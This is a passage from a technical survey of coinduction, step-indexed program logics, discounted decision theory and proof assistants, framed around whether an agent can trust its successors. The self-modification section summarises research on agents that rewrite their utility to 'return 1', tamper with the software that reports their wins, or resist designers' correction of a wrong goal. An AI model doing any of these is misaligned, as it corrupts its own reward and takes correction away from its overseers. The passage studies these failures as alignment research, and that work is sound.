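The stage model of ▷ has the same limitation as plain coinduction. Researchers who verify programs call this style of reasoning step-indexing, and Iris, a widely used logic for programs that share and modify memory, depends on it. *A Higher-Order Logic for Concurrent Termination-Preserving Refinement* (2017) explains that, at index n, a claim about a program in Iris covers only the first n steps of its run. Spies and colleagues explain that such a logic can reason only about finite beginnings of a run, and safety properties are exactly the ones that finite beginnings can settle.

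One might hope to get around this by stating the number of handovers explicitly: "for some n, the program reached after n handovers says yes". In the logic of stages, this is

∃n ▷ⁿ(the program says yes).

For the Procrastinator, "the program says yes" is always false, so the formula amounts to ∃n ▷ⁿ⊥. At stage 5 we can choose n = 5, because five uses of ▷ use up the five remaining steps, and anything holds once no steps remain. At stage 6 we can choose n = 6, and so on. Because n can depend on the stage, the formula holds at every stage and is therefore true in the logic, although no single n makes ▷ⁿ⊥ true at every stage.

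Spies and colleagues use this formula to show that Iris lacks the existential property, meaning that if "some x satisfies F" is true in the logic, then "x satisfies F" is true in it for some particular x. They fix this by numbering the stages with ordinals. At stage ω, no finite number of steps uses up what remains, so ▷ⁿ⊥ is false for every n, and so is the formula. They prove that the existential property holds if the model includes large enough ordinals.

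Using ordinals as stages doesn't fix the guarded definition of "eventually", because the guarded Löb rule still holds and the definition still admits the Procrastinator. A proof that something eventually happens also needs a rank, which *Transfinite Iris* provides. It proves that a program terminates by matching the program's run against a second system that can't run forever, such as a descending sequence of ordinals.

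The logic must also restrict when a proof can use the assumption that the guarded Löb rule provides. In ordinary Iris, the assumption becomes available after one step of the program. This makes it possible to "prove" that an endless loop matches a program that stops immediately, since the second program never has to take a step. In *Transfinite Iris*, the assumption becomes available only after both systems have taken a step. The program may take extra steps while the ordinal stays the same, but these don't make the assumption available. For a line of agents, this means that "a later agent will do it" is acceptable only if the delay has lowered the ordinal.

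Spies and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that stores its past results in a table. If a result isn't there, the function should compute and store it. A one-word slip in the code makes the function call itself again on the same input instead, so it never returns. Ordinary step-indexed logics can still prove that this faulty version is faithful to the original function, which has no table, because it never returns a wrong answer. The new logic can express the stronger requirement that the version with the table must finish whenever the original does, which the faulty version fails.

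*Modular termination verification with a higher-order concurrent separation logic (Intermediate report)* (2022) lists two rules of Iris that no longer hold after this change. One of them allowed a step from "later, some x will work" to "some x will work later". That step fails at stage ω because a different x may work at each earlier stage without any single x working at all of them, as with the Chooser's successors. Another drawback is that *Transfinite Iris* proves liveness only for programs that do one thing at a time.

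The 2017 logic could handle concurrent programs using whole-number stages because it allowed only finitely many possible next states. The same condition made finite rounds of striking out enough for the availability goal Ψ. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) describes a later logic, Trillium, that covers concurrent programs whose scheduler gives every task a turn. Ioannidis and colleagues report that ordinal step-indexing has not been extended to "always eventually" properties. Their own logic handles these with nested fixed points.

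## Goals measured in expected value

Every goal so far is one that a line of successors either meets or doesn't. Decision theory usually works with numbers instead. An agent estimates the expected value of each action, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest. These values are also defined circularly, because the value of acting now includes the value of what the agent or its successors do next.

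### Why discounting gives one answer

In the procrastination paradox, an agent can press a button, which is worth 1, or wait and face the same choice again. Let W be the value of always waiting. Waiting earns nothing and leads back to the same situation, so

W = W.

Every number satisfies this equation, so an agent could value endless waiting at 1, or at 1,000, without contradicting itself. Discounting removes this freedom by multiplying the value of anything one step away by a fixed factor γ below 1. If γ = 0.9, then

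W = 0.9W,

so W must be 0.

Discounting also leaves only one possible value V for acting as well as possible. Without it, V = max(1, V), which holds for every V ≥ 1. Even if the agent uses V = 1, waiting looks as good as pressing, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting never presses. With a discount factor of 0.9, V = max(1, 0.9V), and the only solution is V = 1. Waiting one step is then worth 0.9, so the agent presses now.

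The function that takes W to 0.9W is a contraction. In general, a function F on a space with a distance d is a contraction if, for some fixed γ < 1 and all points x and y,

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ γ d(x, y).

A contraction F can't have two fixed points, because applying F would both preserve and shrink the distance between them. Banach's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the space is nonempty and complete, meaning it has no missing limit points. Applying F repeatedly to any starting point gives a sequence that converges to the fixed point.

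This theorem can serve as a proof rule. Let F be a contraction on a complete space, and let S be a nonempty closed set, meaning that S contains the limit of every convergent sequence in S. If F maps S into itself, then the fixed point of F is in S. As in ordinary coinduction, one checks a single step and needs no base case. *Applications of Metric Coinduction* (Kozen and Ruozzi, 2009) uses the rule for infinite streams, random processes, decision problems and non-well-founded sets. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) explains that the rule is coinductive because it is equivalent to the claim that a certain coalgebra is final.

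Without the requirement that the set be closed, the rule would wrongly imply that endless waiting has a positive value, because multiplying a positive number by 0.9 gives another positive number. The set of positive numbers isn't closed, since its members can approach 0, which lies outside it.

### Decision problems as coalgebras

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices under uncertainty. It has a set S of states and a set A of actions. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes how Feys, Hansen and Moss treated it as a coalgebra in 2018:

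m: S → ℝ × (ΔS)^A.

The map m gives each state s a reward u(s) and, for each action, a probability distribution over next states. Like the chocolate programs, it specifies both a current output and what may come next.

A policy π chooses an action in each state. Its long-term value V_π satisfies the Bellman equation:

V_π(s) = u(s) + γ × (the average of V_π over the next states that π's action may lead to).

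If the rewards are bounded and γ < 1, the right-hand side defines a contraction F_π, and V_π is its only fixed point. Feys, Hansen and Moss characterise this value function as a unique structure-preserving map, much as a state's behaviour is its image under the unique map into a final coalgebra. *Universal Decision Learners* (2026) calls coinduction the natural language for value functions, since a state's value comes from a consistency condition on future states rather than from a finite construction.

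Feys, Hansen and Moss also use a version of the proof rule for values that one can compare, called contraction coinduction. Suppose F is a contraction that preserves order, with fixed point x*. Then:

- if x ≤ F(x), then x ≤ x*;
- if F(x) ≤ x, then x* ≤ x.

The first rule has the same form as the coinduction rule for νΦ, and the second has the form of the rule for μΦ. Both hold here because there is only one fixed point.

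*How to Tame Your LLM* (2025) mentions that the three researchers use their principle to prove policy improvement. The argument suits an agent judging a successor. Suppose a new policy σ chooses, in every state, an action at least as good as π's according to π's own values. Then V_π ≤ F_σ(V_π), so V_π ≤ V_σ by the first rule. A successor can therefore change what the agent does in every state at once, which bisimulation would have ruled out, and checking one step ahead is enough to show that the whole new policy is at least as good.

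*Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) reports another result by Kozen and Ruozzi, that randomising never helps in a Markov decision process. Let V* be the value of always taking the best action. A random policy averages the values of different actions, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. So if a function is nowhere above V*, applying the random policy's Bellman operator to it gives another function that is nowhere above V*. The set of such functions is closed, so it contains the random policy's own value.

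### What discounting does to the chocolate goal

Suppose a program earns 1 each time it says yes to chocolate and 0 each time it says no. If it accepts no successors, it stays in charge. Otherwise it hands over after one answer, and we assume that the accepted successor with the lowest value takes over. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A program has value 10 exactly when it is good, because a refusal by the program or anywhere in its line of successors lowers its value.

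However, the loss in value can be tiny. In the earlier example, L₁ refuses chocolate, and each later Lₙ says yes and accepts only Lₙ₋₁ as its successor. If L₁ accepts no successors, it goes on refusing forever, and the value of Lₙ is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ⁻¹). This is 1 for L₂, about 6.5 for L₁₁, and about 9.9997 for L₁₀₁. An agent that estimates values to three decimal places can hardly tell L₁₀₁ from the Copier, even though the chain from L₁₀₁ reaches L₁ after a hundred handovers and refuses chocolate from then on.

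Discounting prevents endless postponement by making distant events matter less, including distant disasters. A discount factor closer to 1 delays this problem but doesn't remove it.

### How a goal changes after each step

One can also choose the right solution without discounting. McGregor and colleagues study goals of the form "succeed at least once". They model a policy as a transducer and connect it to an environment that reacts to its actions and sometimes emits a success signal, which the agent can't see. The chance of ever succeeding equals the chance of succeeding now, plus the chance of failing now and succeeding later. The constant 1 also satisfies this equation, even where success is impossible, so they define the chance of success as the limit of the chance of succeeding within n steps as n grows, which is the least solution.

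Suppose a policy gives the highest possible chance of success in some environment. The main theorem is that after any action and observation that can occur without success, the rest of the policy is optimal for the rest of the environment, provided that one updates the environment on the action, the observation, and the fact that success has not yet happened. The proof is that if some other continuation did better, switching to it at that point would beat the original policy, which is impossible because the original is optimal.

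The third fact is odd because the agent doesn't know whether it has succeeded, but an example shows why it is needed. At each step, the agent chooses action 0 or 1. The required action is 0 until the first success and 1 afterwards. Each step has a ¾ chance of success as long as the agent has always taken the required action. After one wrong action, success becomes impossible. Always choosing 0 is the best policy, and it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

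Now suppose that after one step the agent updates only on what it has seen. It gives a probability of ¾ to having already succeeded, in which case 1 is now required. It then calculates the chance of a further success:

- always 0: ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ¾ = 13/16;
- always 1: ¼ × ¾ + ¾ × 1 = 15/16.

So the agent switches to 1. But the switch helps only if the agent has already succeeded, and then it has nothing left to achieve. McGregor and colleagues also show that one can always redescribe the environment so that it emits at most one success. The policy remains optimal in the redescribed environment, where updating on actions and observations alone works.

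An exact copy of the original goal can therefore be the wrong goal for a successor. Suppose a driver should take the second exit from a motorway and hands over to a successor after passing the first. The successor's goal should be to take the next exit. If its goal is still "take the second exit" and it starts counting from the handover, it will take the motorway's third exit.

### When memory is limited

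The theorem also covers restricted classes of policies, as long as the class is closed under splicing. Classes of policies with limited memory are not closed under splicing. McGregor and colleagues adapt the well-known puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who can't remember whether any exits have gone by. The driver can only choose a fixed probability p of continuing at each exit. Success requires continuing once and then turning, which has probability p(1 − p). The best choice is p = ½, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

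After the driver passes the first exit, the task is to turn. The same policy now succeeds with probability ½, while a policy that turns 99% of the time would succeed with probability 0.99. The original policy, though optimal for its class at the start, is therefore not optimal for the rest of the drive. If the driver could rewrite its policy while passing the first exit, it could install "always turn" and succeed every time, because the new code would replace the missing memory. A memory-limited agent may therefore want to modify itself even if its original policy was the best it could have had.

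McGregor and colleagues show that this can also happen to agents with memory, by constructing a case for any fixed number n of memory states. The agent must first take a special action and then repeat back each of n possible observations. Repeating them perfectly takes all n states, which leaves none for the special action. The special action is no longer needed after the first step, but the agent still repeats observations less accurately because its policy must be able to produce that action.

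### Which behaviour has a goal

McGregor and colleagues also ask which policies are the single best policy for some environment and goal. If the class of policies is unrestricted, these are exactly the deterministic policies.

For one direction, let π be any deterministic policy, and consider an environment where each step has a ¾ chance of success as long as the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, success is impossible. π eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of departing from π before its first success, so it is less likely to succeed.

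The other direction holds because a random policy is a mixture of two different policies. Its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well, and the random policy isn't the only best one. This argument can fail in a restricted class of policies, because the policies in the mixture may lie outside it. For example, the absent-minded driver's only best policy without memory is a coin-flipping one.

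Every deterministic program is perfectly rational for some goal. For example, a program that always refuses chocolate is perfectly rational for a goal that rewards refusing it. This limits what a parent can learn by asking whether a successor behaves as if it had a goal. To trust the successor, the parent needs evidence that it is optimal for the right goal, updated for what has happened so far.

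### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's rewriting of itself as an explicit action. At each step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and the name of the policy that will determine its next choice. It chooses a name because there are more policies than possible actions, by the same argument of Cantor's that ruled out agents judging all possible behaviours. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, and its future policy follows from that. The utility function scores each history from 0 to 1, and the total value is a discounted sum of these scores.

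Everything depends on how the agent values its future selves. For what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent, the value of an action is the expected value of

(present utility function's score for the next step) + γ × (value of what the next policy will then do).

Two other designs each get part of this wrong.

| Design | Scores the future by | Predicts future actions from | Attitude to rewriting itself |
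|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | the present policy | wants to |
| Ignorant | the present utility function | the present policy | indifferent |
| Realistic | the present utility function | the policy it will have then | makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a hedonistic agent can choose a utility function that gives 1 to everything, choosing it at every step is optimal by the agent's own standard. With γ = 0.9, the agent then gets the maximum value of 10, whether or not it ever says yes to chocolate. Their example is a chess program that uses a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with "return 1". Predicting its future policy correctly would not prevent a hedonistic agent from doing this, because the fault is in how it scores outcomes.

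An ignorant agent expects to go on acting as before, whatever it does to its code. If policies and utilities don't depend on the record of past modifications, the value it calculates is provably the same whichever policy it installs, so it may damage itself by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents has three main assumptions. The initial policy must be optimal by the realistic standard, neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function may depend directly on self-modifications, and the agent must give every possible observation a positive probability. Under these assumptions, at every later step, the current policy chooses an action with the same value under the original utility function as the action the initial policy would have chosen.

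The proof is by induction on time. Suppose the present policy still acts optimally and is about to install one that would act worse after some observation. That observation has positive probability, so installing the worse policy would lower the expected value, which an optimal policy would not do. The argument covers only histories that the agent's choices can produce, so a later policy may still act badly in situations it will never reach.

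This theorem shows that every optimal policy is safe, however it breaks ties, whereas an earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster, and the designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the agent's goal.

Everitt and colleagues list the disadvantages of a goal this stable. If the designers specified the initial utility function incorrectly, the agent will resist their attempts to change it. An agent that is supposed to learn its utility function may rewrite itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't prevent the chess program from tampering with the board software that reports its wins, because tampering changes the program's observations without changing its utility function.

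### Small errors that grow

No real agent optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but let the agent fall short of the best achievable value by up to ε. If beliefs and utilities are again independent of modifications, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

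The first number follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1, and the agent tolerates it if this is at most ε. The second number is the most any agent could lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit on the loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the full 10 from step 67 onwards.

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by constructing a line of policies that act well until a deadline and badly from then on. The chocolate problem already has such a line. L₆₇ says yes and starts a line that says yes 66 times and then refuses forever. The value of that line is about 9.9904, so an agent that tolerates a loss of 0.01 may accept it.

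Losses from other imperfections don't grow in this way. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues also prove bounds that don't increase with time for wrong beliefs and for a wrong discount factor. Such an agent has no reason to install a successor that is worse by its own nearly correct standard.

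These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will decay. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human corrects it. They contrast this agent with one that can't modify itself and stays within ε of the best in every situation. The contrast depends heavily on the assumption that the second agent stays within ε in every situation, because a single program with a built-in clock could also answer yes 66 times and then stop, without modifying itself.

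For the chocolate goal, a designer can prevent the decay by applying the tolerance again at every handover. Let ε be less than 1, and let S be a set of programs that each have a value of at least 10 − ε and accept only members of S. A program that says no loses 1 immediately, so its value is at most 9 and it can't be in S. Every member of S therefore says yes, so S ⊆ Φ(S), and every member is good by ordinary coinduction. If ε = 0.01, L₆₇ is not in S because it accepts L₆₆, whose value is slightly below 9.99.

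### Trust from expected utility

In the models above, the agent can calculate what its future policies will do. Demski and colleagues want an agent to trust later decisions that it can't predict. They replace proof with expected utility, because Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. They describe their theorems as "mathematical sketches".

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observation. The counterfactual mugging puzzle shows why this matters for self-modification. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. But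 an agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay. Before the toss, that agent would want to replace itself with one that pays, so its design doesn't tile. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues doesn't apply, because their environments react only to what the agent actually does.

An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once has no later decision-maker to trust. UDT 1.0 is more interesting because it chooses its response to one observation at a time, which can cause coordination failures. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red button and a green one. It knows which attempt it is on, but by the second attempt it has forgotten its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice is red with probability above ⅔, it chooses red. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself to choose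 green both times.

The first theorem about UDT 1.0 rules out such problems with two assumptions. The first, fairness, is that a policy's value depends only on its effective version, which is the policy with self-modifications removed. The second is that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy looks at least as good as the agent's own action. The proof then follows almost immediately. By fairness, the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself. By the second assumption, each action in the effective version therefore looks at least as good as the agent's own, and none of these actions is a self-modification. Demski and colleagues themselves object that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, not because of how it makes them.

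Their next theorem derives the trust from the agent's knowledge of its own decision procedure. Let m be an action that forces the agent to do a′ when it later sees o′. A modification may change only one response and can't force further modifications. The proof compares m with ordinary actions:

1. By a finer fairness assumption, m is worth the same as a harmless imitation of m, given that the agent will do a′ at o′ anyway.
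2. This is at most the value of the best pair consisting of an ordinary action now and any action at o′.
3. The agent expects at least as much if it knows its action at o′ only by the description "whatever belongs to the best pair". This is an assumption.
4. The agent is certain that the action that looks best at o′ on its own is also the one in the best pair. This assumption rules out the button problem.
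5. The agent is certain that at o′ it will do whatever looks best on its own. So the description in step 3 adds nothing to what it already expects, and some ordinary action now is worth at least as much as m.

The agent never has to know which action it will take at o′, which is consistent with the Vingean principle. But step 3 requires it to know or overestimate how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before finding the move, and call it almost a violation of the principle. The agent also has to calculate expected values of its own expected values, and ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how a limited reasoner can do this consistently.

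The restriction to one changed response matters for an endless line of successors. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could relax it considerably but not remove it. They point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Checking each move against later selves

We can also treat a line of successors as a game in which each version of the agent makes a move, taking as given how later versions and any opponents will behave. An equilibrium is a plan that no player can improve on by changing only its own strategy. If the game never ends, there is no last move to work backwards from, but we can use coinduction instead.

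*A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics for Strategic Games* (Blumensath and Winschel, 2017) represents games as coalgebras. A game's coalgebra maps a state and all players' actions to either an output and a next state, or a final result. A strategy is also a coalgebra, and its state is the player's knowledge. Fixing some players' strategies leaves a smaller game for the others, so fixing the strategies of all players but one leaves a decision problem for a single agent.

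One of their examples is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. Discount later rounds by 0.9, and suppose that each player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Call the situation friendly before the first defection and hostile afterwards. The strategy is worth 10 to each player in the friendly state and 0 in the hostile state. To show that it is an equilibrium, we fix one player's strategy and check the other's moves:

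- In the friendly state, cooperating is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and defecting is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.
- In the hostile state, defecting is worth 0, and cooperating is worth −1.

No single departure from the plan helps. To rule out longer and more complicated departures, let F map any estimate of the two states' values to the values of making the best move now and then receiving that estimate. F is an order-preserving contraction. By the two comparisons, F leaves the values 10 and 0 unchanged, so by contraction coinduction no strategy can do better than these values. The plan is therefore an equilibrium from the start and after any history of play, even one that includes a mistake by a player.

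This step from single moves to whole strategies depends on discounting. Suppose each agent in an endless line can press a button at a penalty of 0.1, and a press by any of them is worth 1 to all of them. Without discounting, suppose every agent plans to wait and claims that waiting is worth 1. Each agent's move passes the check, because pressing is worth 0.9 and waiting leads to an agent with a claimed value of 1. But nobody ever presses, so the plan is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, the claim is inconsistent, because waiting for something worth 1 is worth only 0.95. The only consistent value for endless waiting is then 0, so any agent does better by pressing.

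The step also assumes that an agent's earlier and later selves want the same thing. If each version values the future differently, checking single moves shows only that no version gains by being the only one to depart from the plan. Several versions might still each gain by departing together.

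## Proof assistants and model checkers for coinductive properties

A reader can check by hand the proof that the Copier is good, but proofs about real software can run to thousands of lines, so people use computers to check them. In a proof assistant, someone writes a proof in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. A model checker takes a description of a system and a property, and calculates whether the system has the property without needing a written proof. The system usually has to be finite.

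### Streams and predicates in four assistants

Proof assistants use coinduction to define infinite objects, such as streams, and properties that are greatest fixed points, such as Good. Rocq (formerly Coq), Agda and Isabelle/HOL support both uses. Lean supports only coinductive properties.

Rocq originally defined a stream by how to build it, which is to put a number in front of another stream. Its reference manual warns that such definitions break subject reduction, the guarantee that evaluating an expression never changes its type. Since version 8.9, the manual has recommended defining a stream by what one can observe, its first number and the rest, which is the coalgebraic description with an output and a next state. Rocq can then no longer prove that every stream equals its first number followed by the rest, but users can add this as an axiom without causing a contradiction.

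Agda also has definitions by observation. In a forum post, Altenkirch (2020) gave the example of the conatural numbers, where one can observe only a number's predecessor, which may be missing. Zero has no predecessor, and the infinite number ω from Leroy's lecture is its own predecessor. Isabelle/HOL builds its coinductive types out of ordinary sets, which leaves the kernel unchanged.

Lean had no built-in support for coinduction until recently. In *Core support for coinductive predicates* (October 2025), Różowski announced a command for defining coinductive properties. The command relies on the Knaster–Tarski theorem and needs no change to the kernel. According to Lean's current reference manual, which documents the command, the type theory does not directly support coinductive types. In *Formalizing liveness properties with coinduction* (February 2026), Ioannidis asked how to bring such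 types into CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. The QpfTypes add-on can construct them, but its disclaimer calls it "not at all ready for serious use", and a CSLib contributor thought CSLib could hardly depend on it. Another contributor noted that the new command gives no direct way to define infinite sequences or operations on them.

Różowski starts with properties because they often suffice. For example, one can prove that two states are bisimilar without constructing the set of all behaviours. The chocolate problem needs only a property, so Lean can express it.

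| Assistant | Endless data, such as streams | Coinductive properties, such as Good | Test for a circular definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocq | built in | built in | position of the recursive call |
| Agda | built in | built in | position of the recursive call |
| Isabelle/HOL | constructed from ordinary sets | yes | position of the recursive call, which users can relax; monotonicity for properties |
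| Lean | only through an experimental add-on | yes, since October 2025 | monotonicity |

### Why assistants reject some valid definitions

A proof assistant has to restrict circular definitions, because otherwise a user could prove any statement by assuming it. *Library Cpdt.Coinductive* gives the simplest bad case, a stream called looper defined only as "looper". Haskell allows this definition, but a program that requested the stream's first number would never receive it. The argument "the Copier is good because the Copier is good" is circular in the same way.

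Rocq prevents this with the guardedness check, which looks only at how a definition is written. Each recursive call must be inside at least one constructor (an operation that builds a piece of the result) and inside nothing else. The stream from(n), defined as n followed by from(n + 1), passes. The proof that the Copier is good also passes. It combines two facts, that the Copier says yes and that the only program it accepts, the Copier itself, is good. The combining step is the constructor, and the proof refers to itself only inside that step.

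The manual gives filter, which keeps only the numbers in a stream that pass some test, as an example of a definition that fails. When a number fails the test, filter calls itself without having produced anything, so filtering a stream of odd numbers for even ones would run forever. This justifies rejecting filter as a general operation, but Rocq also rejects it for streams in which infinitely many numbers pass.

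The check rejects some harmless definitions. Let d be the stream that starts with 1 and continues with d + d, where + adds two streams position by position. Each number is twice the one before, so d is 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The recursive calls are inside an addition, which isn't a constructor, so Rocq rejects the definition.

Allowing any function around the call would be a mistake, though. If a stream e is defined as 1 followed by everything in e after its first number, the definition requires only that e's second number equal itself, so that number could be anything.

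Isabelle's corec command can distinguish these two cases with the user's help. The user registers addition as a "friend" by proving that it examines at most one item of each input for every item it outputs, and Isabelle then accepts d. The function that drops the first number doesn't qualify, because it must examine two items before it can output one.

Rocq's guardedness check may reject a correct coinductive proof if the proof applies a lemma to its coinductive hypothesis before using it. Rocq normally runs this check when the proof is complete, so the user may not find out until then.

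Lean's test for properties depends on their meaning instead. Lean replaces the recursive calls with an unknown set S, which turns the definition into an operation like Φ, and then tries to prove that the operation is monotone. If its automatic method fails, the user can supply a proof. Lean correctly rejects the definition of a contrary program because the resulting operation isn't monotone.

### The chocolate problem in Lean

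Here is the problem in Lean, with a proof that the Copier is good:

```lean
variable {P : Type}

def Good (yes : P → Prop) (accepts : P → P → Prop) (x : P) : Prop :=
  yes x ∧ ∀ y, accepts x y → Good yes accepts y
coinductive_fixpoint

theorem copier_good (yes : P → Prop) (accepts : P → P → Prop) (c : P)
    (h₁ : yes c) (h₂ : ∀ y, accepts c y → y = c) : Good yes accepts c := by
  apply Good.coinduct yes accepts (fun x => x = c)
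  · intro x hx
    subst hx
    exact ⟨h₁, h₂⟩
  · rfl
```

P is the set of programs. The body of the definition is the circular equation for Good, and the keyword `coinductive_fixpoint` makes Lean take the equation's greatest solution. Lean also generates the coinduction rule, `Good.coinduct`.

The theorem applies to any program c that says yes and accepts no program other than c. The proof applies the coinduction rule with S = {c}, written `fun x => x = c`. The first bullet point shows that every member of S says yes and accepts only members of S, and the second shows that c is in S. The theorem also covers the Refuser, which accepts no programs at all and therefore none other than itself. For the endless series V₀, V₁, V₂, …, the proof would use the set of all Vₙ instead of {c}.

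Changing the keyword to `inductive_fixpoint` would give the least solution, μΦ. Lean would then generate an induction rule instead, and the theorem would be false for the Copier.

The goal of succeeding again and again, νS. μR. Ω(S, R), takes more work to define. Lean allows coinductive and inductive properties in the same block, but Różowski explains that its automatic check requires each kind to refer to the other only in negative positions, such as after a "not". Ω uses both sets positively, so a user would instead define the inner least fixed point first, with S as a parameter, prove that it is monotone in S, and then use it to define the outer greatest fixed point.

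### What the encoding leaves out

The encoding treats programs as elements of a set. It doesn't represent their source code or how they run, so h₁ and h₂ are assumptions about the Copier. Proving them for a real program would require defining its programming language in Lean and reasoning about its code. It would also require showing that the program always returns an answer, or specifying what happens when it doesn't.

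The Prover would take even more work, because it accepts a program when Peano arithmetic proves a certain sentence. Formalizing it in Lean would require defining Peano arithmetic's formulas and proofs, and expressing "Y is good" as one of those formulas. Lean's logic is strong enough to prove Peano arithmetic sound, so it could then prove that the Prover is good. But an agent that used Lean's own logic to approve its successors would face the Löbian obstacle again.

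The relation `accepts` also assumes that a handover happens only when a program accepts a successor. In practice, someone might replace an agent by copying new files onto its server, or the agent might change its own behaviour by editing its stored notes. If the agent contains a neural network, there may be no practical way to derive "says yes" from its weights. In these cases the theorem may not apply to the agent, even though the proof is valid.

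### Building the set during the proof

The proof about the Copier needed the right S before it could start. Parameterized coinduction, which Hur and colleagues introduced and which Rocq users have in a library called paco, lets the user add to S along the way. Correnson and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness*, give its definition. For a monotone operator F and a set H of remembered claims, let

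G(H) = νX. F(X ∪ H).

A member of G(H) passes the present test and leads only to members of G(H) or of H. Three rules are enough for a proof:

- **Init:** to prove X ⊆ νF, prove X ⊆ G(∅).
- **Accumulate:** to prove X ⊆ G(H), prove X ⊆ G(H ∪ X).
- **Step:** to prove X ⊆ G(H), prove X ⊆ F(H ∪ G(H)).

Take Tick and Tock, which both say yes and each accept only the other. With F = Φ, the proof that Tick is good goes as follows:

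1. By Init, it is enough to show that Tick is in G(∅).
2. By Accumulate, it is enough to show that Tick is in G({Tick}).
3. By Step, Tick must say yes, which it does, and Tock must be in {Tick} ∪ G({Tick}). So it remains to show that Tock is in G({Tick}).
4. By Step again, Tock must say yes, which it does, and Tick must be in {Tick} ∪ G({Tick}). It is, because we remembered it.

Accumulate lets us remember the claim we are trying to prove. This is safe, though it looks circular, because we can use a remembered claim only after a Step. A program in H isn't automatically in G(H), so the proof can't stop at step 2.

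To prove the rule, suppose X ⊆ G(H ∪ X) and let K = G(H ∪ X). By the definition of G, K = F(K ∪ H ∪ X). Since X ⊆ K, this simplifies to K = F(K ∪ H). K is therefore a fixed point of the operator that defines G(H), so K ⊆ G(H), and hence X ⊆ G(H).

A user may also want to finish when the proof reaches a program that is similar to a remembered one but not identical. Proofs that do this are called up-to proofs, and some kinds are unsound, as the earlier false proof about an active and an idle program showed. Damien Pous found a general condition that makes them safe. Let clo be a monotone operation that enlarges a set by adding similar programs. It is compatible with F if

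clo(F(S)) ⊆ F(clo(S)) for every S.

For the chocolate goal, let clo(S) contain every program that some member of S simulates, where simulation includes giving the same answer to chocolate. This operation is compatible with Φ, by the same argument used to show that any program a good program simulates is also good. The user can therefore end the proof on reaching any program that a remembered program simulates.

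Pous's coinduction library for Rocq provides this kind of reasoning. It uses the fact that the union of all compatible operations is itself compatible, so a proof can start without specifying which shortcut it will need. GPACO, by Zakowski and colleagues, extends parameterized coinduction with compatible shortcuts and marks whether the remembered claims are currently usable.

### Programs that never stop

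To apply these rules to code, one needs a mathematical object that stands for a running program. Interaction trees are a common choice in Rocq. Ioannidis and colleagues use a variant with four kinds of node:

- a return node, where the program stops with a result;
- an event node, where the program does something and waits for a reply, with one branch for every possible reply;
- a silent node, for a step of internal computation;
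- a choice node, where the program takes one of finitely many branches at random or for reasons the model leaves out.

The tree is coinductive, so its branches may be infinitely long. A chocolate program would be a tree whose first event requests a question as input. One branch handles the offer of chocolate, and each possible successor's source code has its own branch. A program that accepts infinitely many successors can't use a choice node for the handover, but it can use an event whose reply names the successor.

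Two trees are equivalent if they differ only in finite runs of silent nodes. A loop is therefore equivalent to the same loop with its first iteration written out. A program that computes silently forever isn't equivalent to one that returns a result. Rocq can also turn these trees into executable code, so the program that runs can be the one the proof is about.

Interaction trees have good support for proving that two programs behave alike. Correnson and Finkbeiner point out that these methods don't cover temporal statements such as "this eventually happens". Ioannidis and colleagues built Ticl, a logic meant to fill this gap. It consists of 50 lemmas about sequences, loops and other parts of programs, whose proofs take more than 20,000 lines of Rocq. A user applies a lemma to a loop and never has to write an induction inside a coinduction.

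The scheduler described earlier, in which a thread x must run again and again, shows how this works. The user supplies an invariant, which is that x is somewhere in the queue. Ticl's rule for endless loops then asks for three proofs:

1. The invariant holds at the start.
2. Each round of the loop finishes and preserves the invariant.
3. From any state where the invariant holds, x eventually reaches the front.

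The third proof again uses x's position in the queue as the rank.

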